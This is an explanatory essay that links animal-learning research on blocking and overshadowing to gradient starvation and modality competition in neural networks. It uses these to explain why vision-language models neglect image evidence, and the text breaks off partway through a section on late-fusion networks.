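# Cue competition and why multimodal models ignore safety-relevant evidence

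## Blocking, overshadowing and the models in question

Cue competition is a family of effects in which an animal or person learns little about a signal, or barely responds to it, because another predictor of the same outcome was present during training. A cue here is any input feature or channel that can help predict an outcome or a correct answer, such as a tone, a light, the wording of a question or an image. Ivan Pavlov described one such effect in dogs in the 1920s, and the best-known experiments, on rats, date from the 1960s. Some AI models that take several kinds of input, or modalities, show a fault that looks similar. A model receives an image, a voice or an instruction that should determine its answer, but gives the same answer it would have given without it. When the model is judging safety, the input it ignores may be the one that contains the evidence of danger.

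Counting tests show the fault clearly. *CounterCount* (2026) pairs ordinary synthetic images with copies in which only the number of some part has changed. Across 16 vision-language models (models that take images and text and produce text), accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the errors gave the usual number. People's accuracy remained near-perfect. In an earlier test, in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the legs of animals shown with three or five legs and were right 2.12% of the time. The same researchers trained a simple linear classifier to read the leg count from the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. It was right 95.26% of the time, so poor vision does not seem to be the reason for the models' errors.

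The cue that wins this competition is usually called the language prior, meaning the answer a model would predict from wording and general knowledge without the image. The term does not explain why the language prior wins, particularly in models trained on a great many images. Research on animal learning offers a possible explanation, which depends on the order in which the learner encountered the cues.

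### Kamin's experiment

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments on hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Four times a day, a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so the drop in pressing measures what it has learned about the signal. Kamin expressed this drop as a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat almost stopped pressing.

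The signals were a white noise, an overhead light in an otherwise dark chamber, or both at once. One group had sixteen trials of noise followed by shock, then eight trials of noise and light together followed by the same shock. Kamin then switched on the light alone. The control group had the eight combined trials but not the first sixteen. Kamin used two further groups to check for other explanations.

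| Group | First phase | Second phase | Median ratio to light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first | noise, 16 trials | noise and light, 8 trials | .45 |
| Control without a first phase | none | noise and light, 8 trials | .05 |
| Reversed order | noise and light, 8 trials | noise, 16 trials | .25 |
| Noise only | noise, 24 trials | none | .44 |

Rats in the control group almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that had learned about the noise first kept pressing almost as usual, although the light had preceded shock just as often for them. Their ratio matched that of rats that had never seen the light before the test. The reversed group had the same trials as the noise-first group in the opposite order and still showed clear fear of the light, although four days had passed since its last combined trial. So neither the number of shocks nor the amount of experience with the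 noise explains the result.

This effect is called blocking. Little is learned about a new cue because the cue paired with it was trained first and already predicts the outcome. In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reported that blocking worked equally well when the light and noise swapped roles. It also persisted when the second phase was longer, with the ratio to light still at .45 after 24 combined trials. Shortening the first phase from sixteen noise trials to four weakened blocking, giving a ratio of .26.

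Kamin showed that the rats noticed the light, refuting his initial guess that the noise held their attention too firmly. Across all the experiments, 153 rats had sixteen noise trials followed by at least one combined trial. On the first combined trial, before any shock could teach them about the light, their median ratio rose from .02 to .15. The light had disturbed a well-practised response, which it could hardly have done if the rats hadn't noticed it. The rats could also learn about the light quickly when it signalled a change in the shock. When Kamin omitted the shock after the combined signal, they began to treat the combination differently from the noise after a single trial. When he instead raised the shock from 1 milliampere in the noise trials to 4 in the combined trials, blocking nearly disappeared, with a ratio of .14. A strong shock throughout both phases did not have this effect,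 so the effect depended on the change in strength.

Kamin concluded that an animal learns about the signals before a shock only if the shock is to some degree surprising. An outcome is not surprising when it follows a redundant cue, one that adds no information about the outcome once the other cues are known. Eelen (2018) concluded more generally in *Classical Conditioning* that an animal may not connect two events even if they always occur together.

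### Overshadowing

Overshadowing, unlike blocking, needs no first phase. It occurs when an animal learns little about one cue because another cue, new at the same time, is learned faster or is more noticeable. Pavlov had reported it for pairs of strong and weak signals, and Kamin reproduced it with untrained rats by turning the noise down from 80 to 50 decibels. After eight trials of soft noise and light together, the ratio was .03 to the light and .42 to the noise. Rats could learn about the soft noise when it was presented alone, but more slowly.

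Kamin suspected that overshadowing might be blocking on a small scale. If rats learn about the light within a few trials, the light already predicts the shock before they would start learning about the soft noise. On this account, anything that lets the rats learn about both signals quickly should remove the effect, however unequal the signals are. This would not follow if overshadowing were simply a contest of loudness against brightness. A stronger shock speeds up learning about every signal, and with a 4-milliampere shock, rats trained on the same light and soft noise suppressed almost totally to each.

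Blocking and overshadowing are easy to confuse because both end with a neglected cue. They differ in the order of training, which matters for experimental design. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Selectivity in associative learning* that researchers often use an overshadowing group as the control for blocking, since both groups meet the two cues together but only the blocking group has learned about the competing cue beforehand. Kamin used this kind of control group.

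### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation. In the notation of Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a program for simulating such models, and with the trial numbers left out, it reads:

ΔVₓ = αₓ β (λ − ΣV)

Vₓ is the associative strength of cue x, the degree to which the learner expects the outcome when x appears, and ΔVₓ is the change in that strength on one trial. αₓ is the salience of the cue (how noticeable it is), β is the salience of the outcome, and their product is a learning rate. λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all cues present on the trial. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome predicted by all the present cues together.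 The strength of an absent cue does not change.

Cues compete when a learning equation compares the outcome with their summed strength. Earlier equations of this type compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately, so a second cue would gain strength as if it were alone.

In this example, both cues have a learning rate of 0.3 and the maximum associative strength, λ, is 1. Cue A first appears alone with the outcome. On the first trial the error is 1 and A gains 0.3; on the second the error is 0.7 and A gains 0.21. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so after ten trials A's strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. Cue B then appears together with A. The error on the first combined trial is only about 0.028, so B gains less than 0.01. Because both cues now correct the same error, it shrinks by 60% per trial, and each cue gains half of the 0.028 in total. B's strength therefore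 ends at about 0.014.

In a control without the first phase, both cues start from zero. B gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and levels off at 0.50. This is about 35 times as much learning about B as the same number of combined trials produces after the first phase.

Overshadowing follows from the same arithmetic. B reaches only 0.50 in the control because it is trained with A; by itself it would approach 1. If B is also less salient, with a learning rate of 0.05 against 0.3 for A, it reaches only about 0.14. Kamin's stronger shock corresponds to a higher λ, which makes the prediction error positive again, so B can gain strength.

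The rule also predicted effects nobody had looked for. If a rat learns separately that each of two signals means food, the two together should predict a double portion. An ordinary portion then produces a negative error, so both signals should lose strength even though food still follows them. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes an experiment that found this loss. Rescorla, one of the model's inventors, also calls it oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways".

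The simplest equation does not produce one of Kamin's own results. After sixteen noise trials, some rats had sixteen more in which noise and light together brought shock and noise alone brought none, so only the light distinguished the two kinds of trial. With the learning rate used above, the rule gives the light an associative strength of about 0.6 after such a schedule. Yet the rats showed no sign of telling the trials apart and no suppression to the light alone, whereas rats without the first phase learned the discrimination easily. This version of the effect is more disturbing for anyone concerned about AI models, because early training made the rats neglect a cue that was no longer redundant. Psychologists still dispute how reliably blocking occurs and which theory explains it best.

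### Why the comparison is more than a figure of speech

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the same equation as the delta rule, the later name for a method of training simple networks that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960.

The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the derivation. Let xᵢ be 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it is absent, and let wᵢ be its weight. The prediction is the weighted sum r̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the actual outcome is r. Measure the mistake by its square, (r − r̂)². The slope of this quantity with respect to a single weight is −2xᵢ(r − r̂). Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, moves every weight a small step against the slope, which gives

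Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (r − r̂)

where the step size η has absorbed the factor of 2. Write V for w and λ for r, and this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with equal salience for all cues. Anything that learns a weighted sum by gradient descent on squared error will show blocking, whether or not it has ever been near a rat.

Large models also learn by gradient descent, but usually with a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The error signal for the correct token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. If the text of a question has already raised that probability to 0.97, the error signal is only 0.03, so the model can learn little about the image.

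How far this carries over to large networks has to be tested. The rule only adds its inputs, whereas a large network multiplies them and transforms them nonlinearly through many layers, and its cues share weights. Even formally equivalent models can predict different results for the same conditioning experiment, as Dawson (2008) found when comparing the rule with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The identity with the delta rule makes it reasonable to look for blocking in large models, but not safe to assume it occurs.

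### How the models work and what grounding means

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the three parts of a typical vision-language model. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, already trained on text alone, receives the converted patches alongside the words of the question and processes both in the same way.

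Developers differ in which parts they train, and when. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) follows the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open model. This recipe first trains only the projector, on 558,000 pairs of images and texts, and then trains the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. According to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba first trained the encoder of its Qwen 2.5 VL models to match images with their captions, and then trained all three parts together on questions about images. Alibaba also started from a finished language model.

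Multimodal training resembles Kamin's design in that text comes first and images are added later, while the text remains. The resemblance is loose in two ways. Kamin's noise predicted the same shock that the light was later paired with, whereas a language model first learns to predict text of every kind, only some of which is relevant to the questions it will later answer about images. The image is also not an entirely new cue, because the encoder was already trained separately, although the connection between its output and the answer is new.

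A vision-language-action policy extends the design to robots, taking camera images and a written instruction as input and producing robot movements. Developers commonly start from a vision-language model and continue its training on recorded demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Each example contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements, and training adjusts the policy until its output is close to those movements. The text can just as well be the neglected cue in such a policy. If every demonstration in a particular kitchen shows the robot picking up the cup, the policy can predict the movement from the sight of the kitchen without using the instruction.

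A model's answer is grounded if it depends on the evidence it is supposed to rest on. A correct answer is weak evidence of grounding. A model that says a dog has four legs may have counted them or may only know that dogs usually have four, which is why *CounterCount* needs its altered pictures. Another common check is to remove the evidence. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs every test with a "blind" control, in which the same model gets the same text prompt without the image, and reports how much accuracy the image adds.

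### What a demonstration of blocking needs

The blind control removes a cue at test to show whether the trained model depends on it. To test whether earlier learning explains why a cue has so little influence, Kamin's control omits the first phase of training. Studies of multimodal models routinely include something like the blind control. Without Kamin's control, they can show that a model neglects a cue, but they cannot attribute the neglect to blocking.

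A full demonstration has four components:

- a first phase, in which one cue alone comes to predict the outcome;
- a compound phase, in which the new cue accompanies it and the outcome stays the same;
- a control group that has the same compound phase without the first phase;
- a test of the added cue alone.

*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a different control, in which the learner encounters the two cues on separate trials. In the worked example, B would then approach 1, and its difference from 0.014 would be about twice as large. But about half of that difference would come from overshadowing, which occurs without any first phase.

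Testing the added cue alone is easy when the cue is a light, but harder when it is an image, because a model usually needs a question as well. The nearest equivalent is to ask a question whose wording gives no hint of the answer. Many studies instead use a cue-conflict test, in which two inputs support different answers and the response shows how much weight each receives. *CounterCount* does this with altered pictures. Conflict tests are well suited to studying grounding, but a model might have learned a good deal about images and still answer from a stronger expectation based on text.

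That leaves three possible accounts of any neglected input, and they call for different evidence.

Training may never have built a usable connection from the input to the answer. If so, the model should fail even when nothing competes with the input. A classifier that reads the leg count from an encoder's output shows that the information was available at that point, but the later parts of the model may still never have learned to use it.

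A model may have learned to use a cue but fail to do so. Boddez and colleagues' definition of cue competition includes this case, since it covers cues that are "poorly learned or poorly expressed". Recovery without new training suggests that the cue had been learned. In *CounterCount*, models relied more on the image when a prompt warned them that the count might be unusual, or when they could reason before answering. Redirecting their attention towards the parts to be counted also moved their answers closer to what the picture showed. The models must therefore have already had at least some of the skill they seemed to lack.

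Alternatively, the input may have been redundant in training, so that a learner lost nothing by ignoring it. Redundancy is a property of the data and can occur alongside either of the other possibilities. Learners don't always ignore redundant inputs, however. In Kamin's control group, the light and the noise always came together, so each was redundant given the other, but the rats still learned to fear the light.

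## How well blocking holds up in animals, and what might cause it

Researchers have reported blocking in rats, rabbits, honeybees, snails and people, and textbooks present it as a basic fact about learning. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) tried to produce blocking in fifteen experiments on mice and rats and failed every time. They wanted a dependable procedure for studying the processes behind blocking and had not set out to discredit it. Some of them had obtained the effect before.

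### Fifteen failures

All fifteen experiments shared a basic design. Animals in the blocking group first learned that cue A preceded an outcome, then received A together with a new cue, X, before the same outcome. Animals in the control group had the same combined trials but had first learned about a different cue, B. Every animal then received X alone. In the first ten experiments, the outcome was a shock, and the researchers measured how much less the animals worked for food or drink, much as Kamin did. In the last five, the outcome was food, and the researchers counted how often the animals put their heads into the food tray.

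Kamin's main control group skipped the first phase, so those rats had felt no shocks before the combined trials, while the noise-first rats had felt sixteen. Animals get used to shocks, so this difference in exposure might explain part of the difference in fear. Kamin's reversed-order group does not fully rule this out, because it had as many shocks in total but most of them came after the combined trials. Teaching the control group about cue B first gives both groups equal experience with the outcome.

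The same problem would arise with a vision-language model. A control model never trained on text would differ from the ordinary one in far more than its knowledge of the competing cue. A fairer control would be trained on just as much text, but none that helps with the later questions.

None of the fifteen experiments produced a statistically significant blocking effect. Two came close, but similar follow-up experiments did not reproduce the trend. For the last experiment, Maes and colleagues copied a published procedure that had produced blocking, registered their plan in advance and used 60 rats, enough for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. The first phase worked as intended, with the blocking group responding more to A than the control group did. Neither group responded to X, a light. The rats did learn about the light when it alone was later paired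 with food, so the sounds had apparently overshadowed it equally in both groups.

A failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Across the fifteen experiments it was 0.13, so the data were nearly eight times as probable if blocking was absent. They then added eleven blocking effects from their own earlier papers, and the factor rose above 100 in favour of blocking. The enlarged set covered all the rodent blocking experiments any of them had been involved in, apart from two early failures with missing details, so selective publication can hardly explain the result. They concluded that blocking is real but depends heavily on details of the procedure, and that nobody knows which ones matter.

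### Whether the two cues share a modality

Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that theorists did know at least one of those details. In ten of the fifteen experiments, A and X were both sounds. According to several recent models, an animal is more likely to treat two similar cues as a single new whole, or configuration, than as two separate elements. What it has learned about A then carries over only partly to the combination, so the outcome is somewhat surprising again and the animal still has something to learn.

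A calculation based on the configural theory of the psychologist John Pearce shows the effect. Suppose that half of what an animal learns about A transfers to the combination, and half of what it learns about the combination transfers to X. After full training with A, the combination starts with a strength of 0.5 and gains another 0.5 of its own. Half of that gain, 0.25, transfers to X. Without the first phase, the combination gains the full 1, and 0.5 transfers to X. Blocking therefore halves the response to X, whereas it almost abolished the response under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which assumes that everything transfers. If only a fifth transfers at each step, X ends at 0.16 with the first phase and 0.20 without it, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

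Soto set aside three more experiments because the control animals barely responded to X, so the blocking group could not respond any less (a floor effect). That left two experiments, both on mice, in which a light should have blocked a tone. Tones may have been more noticeable to the mice than lights. Another research group had found that a light could block a sound in mice only after unusually long training with the light.

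In their rejoinder, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) disputed that theory had predicted their results. Many earlier experiments had found blocking with two cues of the same modality. The models predict a complete absence of blocking only if configural processing is extreme, and they contain no rule for when it should be. Two of the three models that Soto simulated also predict weak responding to X in both groups, as in the calculation above, but the animals in the ten same-modality experiments responded strongly in both. Soto's third model predicts strong responding because it assumes that an animal can take A, X and their combination as signs of one hidden cause. But that assumption makes it hard to explain why similar cues should ever overshadow each other.

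The rejoinder also put the chance of missing a genuine effect in all ten experiments below 0.01%. The true chance may be higher, because the calculation used effect sizes from published studies, which are probably too large if, as the same researchers suspect, failures to find an effect tend to go unpublished.

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sided with Soto and added a practical objection. Kamin had judged each rat by its first test trial, whereas Maes and colleagues averaged over several presentations of X without the outcome, up to ten in some experiments. Over those presentations, responding is likely to fade in every group and the differences between groups are likely to shrink. This objection is reasonable. The straw man charge is unreasonable, because Maes and colleagues had modelled their procedures on successful studies and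 said plainly that blocking exists.

For multimodal models, the most interesting prediction in this dispute is that blocking should be stronger between modalities than within one. Soto knew of no direct test, but Seraganian had published one in 1974. Pigeons first learned a discrimination based on either the angle of a line or sounds, and then colours were added. Both kinds of training blocked learning about the colours. According to Maes and colleagues, studies of bees also suggest that modality makes little difference.

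Other evidence is indirect and mixed. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (2021), a modelling study of the fruit fly, contrasts insect experiments that found no clear blocking between cues of the same modality with locust experiments that found strong blocking across modalities. But those experiments also differed in species and procedure. In *Intramodal blocking between olfactory stimuli in rats*, one odour blocked another, and the effect closely resembled blocking between modalities.

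Deery and Commins (2025) found no blocking in people in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*. They had 60 volunteers search for a hidden target in a virtual pool. People who had first learned to find it with one landmark later used an added landmark about as well as the control groups did, spending 54% of the test in the correct quarter of the pool, against 59% and 46% for the controls. This result fits Soto's prediction, since both landmarks were visual, but does not test it, because the study had no comparison group with landmarks of two modalities. In 2018 Maes and colleagues knew of no rodent experiment that had varied modality for this purpose, and Sosa and Treviño (2026) review the dispute in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* without citing one.

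On Soto's account, blocking depends on how much of the learning about one cue survives when another is added. The account suggests that text and images should favour blocking in a vision-language model because they belong to different modalities. But the model's projector converts image patches into the same format as words, so the difference in modality for a human observer does not determine how the network will combine them.

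### What could make the added cue weak

Boddez and colleagues sort the possible causes of blocking by when they act: while the animal is learning (encoding), between learning and the test (retention), or when it responds (performance). Encoding and performance correspond to two of the explanations for why an AI model neglects an input, which are that it never learned about the input, or that it learned but doesn't use what it learned. In Boddez and colleagues' framework, the causes can also work together, and a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one. But a later stage can't recover a cue that the learner never processed, because nothing about it is in memory.

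The Rescorla-Wagner rule places blocking at encoding, where a prediction error close to zero leaves X with almost no strength.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals instead stop attending to the poorer predictor. In the previous section's worked example, A had a strength of about 0.97 when the second cue was introduced with a strength of zero. The prediction from A alone is off by about 0.03 and the prediction from the new cue alone is off by 1, so attention to A rises and attention to the new cue falls.

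In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued almost the reverse, that animals attend to cues that have been followed by a surprise because they still have something to learn about those cues. The outcome here differs from the combined prediction by only 0.03, so attention to both cues falls, including the reliable one. In their simple forms, both attentional theories let attention change only after a trial ends. Animals should therefore learn about X normally on the first combined trial, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking from the start.

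Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis attributes blocking to performance rather than learning. On this view, the animal learns that X goes with both the outcome and A. When X appears alone, it calls up the outcome both directly and through A, and the animal responds only to the extent that the direct link is stronger than the indirect one. Separate training with A strengthens the indirect link and so suppresses the response. Pearce's configural theory also gives performance a role, because X alone only partly resembles the trained combination and so retrieves the memory of the outcome weakly.

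Blocking in people may result from reasoning. If two causes together usually produce a larger effect than either alone, and adding X to A did not increase the effect, people can conclude that X is probably not a cause. They can reason this way at any of the three stages.

| Explanation | Why X has little influence | Later learning about X | After A loses its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | the outcome causes almost no prediction error | normal speed | X stays weak |
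| Mackintosh | attention shifts to the better predictor | slower | X stays weak |
| Pearce-Hall | attention falls when nothing is surprising | slower | X stays weak |
| Comparator | A's link to the outcome suppresses the response | normal speed | X recovers |
| Configural (Pearce) | X resembles the trained combination only in part | normal speed | X stays weak |
| Inference | X seems to have added nothing | no fixed prediction | X recovers if the person reconsiders |

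### Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Kamin's stronger shock restored learning about the light, an effect known as unblocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this easily, but it has more difficulty when the outcome becomes smaller. The prediction error is then negative, so the rule predicts that the added cue X will become a signal for less of the outcome. In Pearce and Hall's theory, a surprise in either direction restores attention.

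*Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem* describes such a case. Rats ran for a large reward on some trials and found nothing on others, and they learned to tell the trials apart by internal cues. When the experimenter then added brightness cues that marked the same difference, the rats failed to learn about them. Two other groups had found a small reward, rather than nothing, on the poorer trials of the first phase. The experimenter removed this small reward when adding the brightness cues, and these rats showed weaker blocking. Surprise clearly mattered, but the experiment does not show that it worked through attention. The rats could also have told the trials apart by learning that one brightness signalled no reward, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule allows.

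Later learning is a better test of attention. If a blocked cue merely lacks an association, an animal should learn about it at the usual speed once the cue starts to predict something new. Boddez and colleagues cite experiments in which learning was slower, even when the new outcome differed from the old one. Psychologists call this learned inattention, and it may help to explain Kamin's most troubling result, in which rats trained first with the noise ignored the light even when it was the only cue that distinguished shock trials from safe ones. The first few combined trials could have reduced the rats' attention to the light before they learned that the noise was no longer reliable.

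Slow learning is still an indirect measure of attention, because it depends on the assumption that attention sets the speed of learning. Eye tracking in people avoids that assumption. Participants looked at blocked cues less than at other cues, and looked at them even less as training went on. But they might have looked away because they had already concluded that the cue was useless, in which case inattention would be a result of blocking and not its cause. Attention and a shared prediction error can also operate together, and Sosa and Treviño describe several hybrid models that include both.

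Attention can also be a choice about where to look. Sosa and Treviño recount a simulation by Anokhin and colleagues in which an artificial agent had to pick one of two directions, and could find out which was right only by making a detour to see a cue. It learned to do so. When the researchers added a second cue with the same information, the agent did not go to it, because the first had already removed its uncertainty. Such an agent never collects the evidence it would need to learn about the second cue.

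Deliberate inference is easiest to test by changing what people believe about causes. Blocking grew stronger when experimenters told participants that the effects of two causes add up, and weaker when they told them the opposite. It was also stronger when the outcome was below its maximum, as the reasoning requires. If A alone already produces the largest possible effect, nobody can see whether X would have added to it. Giving people a second task that occupied their working memory reduced blocking, which suggests that some of it takes effort.

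Reasoning does not seem to be the whole explanation, because blocking can occur when the inference is not valid. In the first experiment of *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023), 200 people judged whether foods caused allergies. Their average allergy rating was 0.61 for control foods and 0.55 for blocked foods, a small effect. They rated blocked foods 0.51 when the causes' effects added together and 0.59 when they did not, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. Any blocking when the effects did not add together was slight.

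Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite (2022), in *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, note a common argument that people can infer nothing from the combined trials about whether X is a cause. A low rating might then reflect uncertainty more than a belief that X is harmless, and an experiment that records only one rating cannot distinguish the two.

Events after training can change the response to an absent cue. In backward blocking, people first see A and X together with the outcome and then A alone with the outcome, and their response to X falls. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this because it leaves the strength of absent cues unchanged. In later versions, A reminds people of X during the second phase, and X's strength falls as A's rises. Another proposal is that people mentally replay the earlier combined trials. By then the two cues together overpredict the outcome,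 so each replay lowers the strength of both, and only A regains its strength from the real trials.

The most direct test of whether an animal has learned about X is to extinguish A after ordinary blocking, by presenting it repeatedly without the outcome, and then test X. The comparator hypothesis predicts that the response to X will recover, even though the animal has had no new training with X. The evidence is divided. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported recovery in 1999, but Holland found none that same year, and neither did Dopson, Pearce and Haselgrove in 2009.

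Recovery, where it occurs, does not prove that the original learning was intact. Under the revised learning models, X would gain strength during extinction if A reminds the animal or person of X. A finding in people counts against this as a full explanation. Boddez and colleagues reported that the response to X increased only in the context where extinction had taken place, but a general change in the stored link between X and the outcome should have appeared in other contexts too. The result would make sense if people judged X at the test by recalling what they currently knew about A.

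The comparator hypothesis is also incomplete, because it does not explain why people look less and less at a blocked cue during training. Boddez and colleagues therefore doubt that blocking has a single cause. The equivalent of extinction for a neglected image would be to make the text less trustworthy after training, without teaching the model more about images. The warning in *CounterCount* that a count might be unusual came close to this, and the models relied more on the image.

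## Networks trained on two inputs at once

The rats in Kamin's overshadowing experiment received the light and the soft noise together from the first trial. Similarly, a neural network trained from random weights on two inputs at once has no earlier training on either input, yet it may end up depending almost entirely on one of them.

### A shared error signal

Take a network that sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its output f is a number whose sign gives the class. Multiplying f by the correct label y gives the margin, m = yf, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its slope with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + eᵐ), so in the simplest case, without hidden layers, gradient descent changes the weight of a cue with value x by

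Δw = η y x / (1 + eᵐ)

where η is the step size. The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) measures how wrong the network still is on that example. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero. At a margin of 4, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 98%, it is about 0.018. Every cue in the example has its push scaled by this same factor, whichever cue raised the margin. If a fast cue has brought the margin to 4, a slower cue receives about one twenty-eighth of the push it would have had at the start.

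A small example shows this effect over a whole training run. Two cues both predict the label perfectly, but cue A always has a value of 3 in the direction of the correct label, and cue B always has a value of 1. The weights start at zero and the steps are very small, so training time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table shows how much B contributes to the margin.

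| Training time | B trained with A | B trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

The arithmetic produces overshadowing. B at first learns half as much as it would alone, and later only about an eighth. If training continued indefinitely, this share would approach a tenth. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same final share when A's learning rate is nine times B's.

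### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied this process in networks with hidden layers. Their simplest example uses points in a plane from two classes, where both coordinates help to tell the classes apart. They trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1. Horizontal position was now enough to bring the loss close to zero, and the network ignored vertical position.

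The new boundary ran very close to the training points, although a curved boundary with more room on both sides was possible. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture or the common forms of regularisation.

Under their formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features have unequal strength and are weakly coupled, meaning that they occur partly in the same examples. The proof treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights and adds a small penalty on large weights. Starvation would not occur if each example contained only one feature, just as cues do not compete in animals without combined trials.

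In one experiment, networks learned to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images, with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable without the competing cue. But colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even an ideal learner would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed, and would also have failed the test. The low score therefore doesn't show that the network gave colour more weight than its training data justified.

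Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weak features protects a network from overfitting when the dominant feature remains reliable.

### What newer work changes

The original proof covers networks that behave almost linearly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for the complete training of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Each input is a long list of plus and minus signs. The label depends on whether the first two signs differ, so neither sign predicts it alone. A third sign matches the label in all but a small share of examples.

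The network's responses to both cues grow exponentially early in training, but the easy cue starts with a much stronger training signal. Once the network predicts from the easy cue, its large margins on examples where the cues agree suppress the growth of its response to the harder one. If the cues conflict in a small enough share of examples, accuracy on those examples falls towards zero while accuracy on the rest approaches 100%. Earlier work had proved that such a network learns the harder cue from about the same amount of data when the easy cue is absent. This is the proper control for overshadowing, and it shows that the easy cue's presence prevents the network from learning the harder one.

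The outcome appears to change if a fixed share of the examples conflicts with the easy cue. Those examples keep producing errors, which eventually stop the easy cue from growing. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, the network then learned the harder cue and classified both kinds of example correctly. It kept the easy cue in a separate group of neurons.

In an idealised calculation for a single neuron, the harder cue grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of conflicting examples (unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule). The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. A cue that matters in only a few examples may therefore be learnable in principle but still unlearned when training ends.

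Networks trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy can also neglect features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on squared error, with examples that form clusters. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. Common features therefore dominate only when the data are noisy. With a variance of 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83.

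Their result also shows a limit of the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy. Under a strong penalty, a linear network trained on cross-entropy converges to the same boundary as one trained on squared error, which can still favour the common feature. But in this simple case, the weight on the rare feature does not depend on how common the other feature is. The weight is small because few examples contain the rare feature, not because a competing cue has already reduced the error.

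The same objection applies to *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), which extends gradient starvation to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply in directions related to syntax than in those related to meaning. Near a minimum, the gradient in each direction is its curvature multiplied by its remaining distance, so syntax receives most of each update, even if the error signal doesn't shrink. But under this approximation each direction approaches its minimum independently, so meaning would be learned just as slowly if syntax were already perfect, though steep directions do limit the step size, which slows learning in the others. Showing competition requires an experiment in which the slower cue is learned better when the faster one is removed.

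### When each modality has its own encoder

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) made that comparison for whole modalities in *Modality Competition*. They wanted to explain why a network trained on several modalities sometimes performs worse than the best network trained on only one.

Their network uses late fusion, in which each modality has its own encoder and the outputs are combined only at the end. Each encoder has a single layer, and the network adds the two sets of outputs to score K possible classes. Every class has a characteristic feature in each modality. In a small share of examples, which may differ between modalities, that feature is too faint to identify the class.

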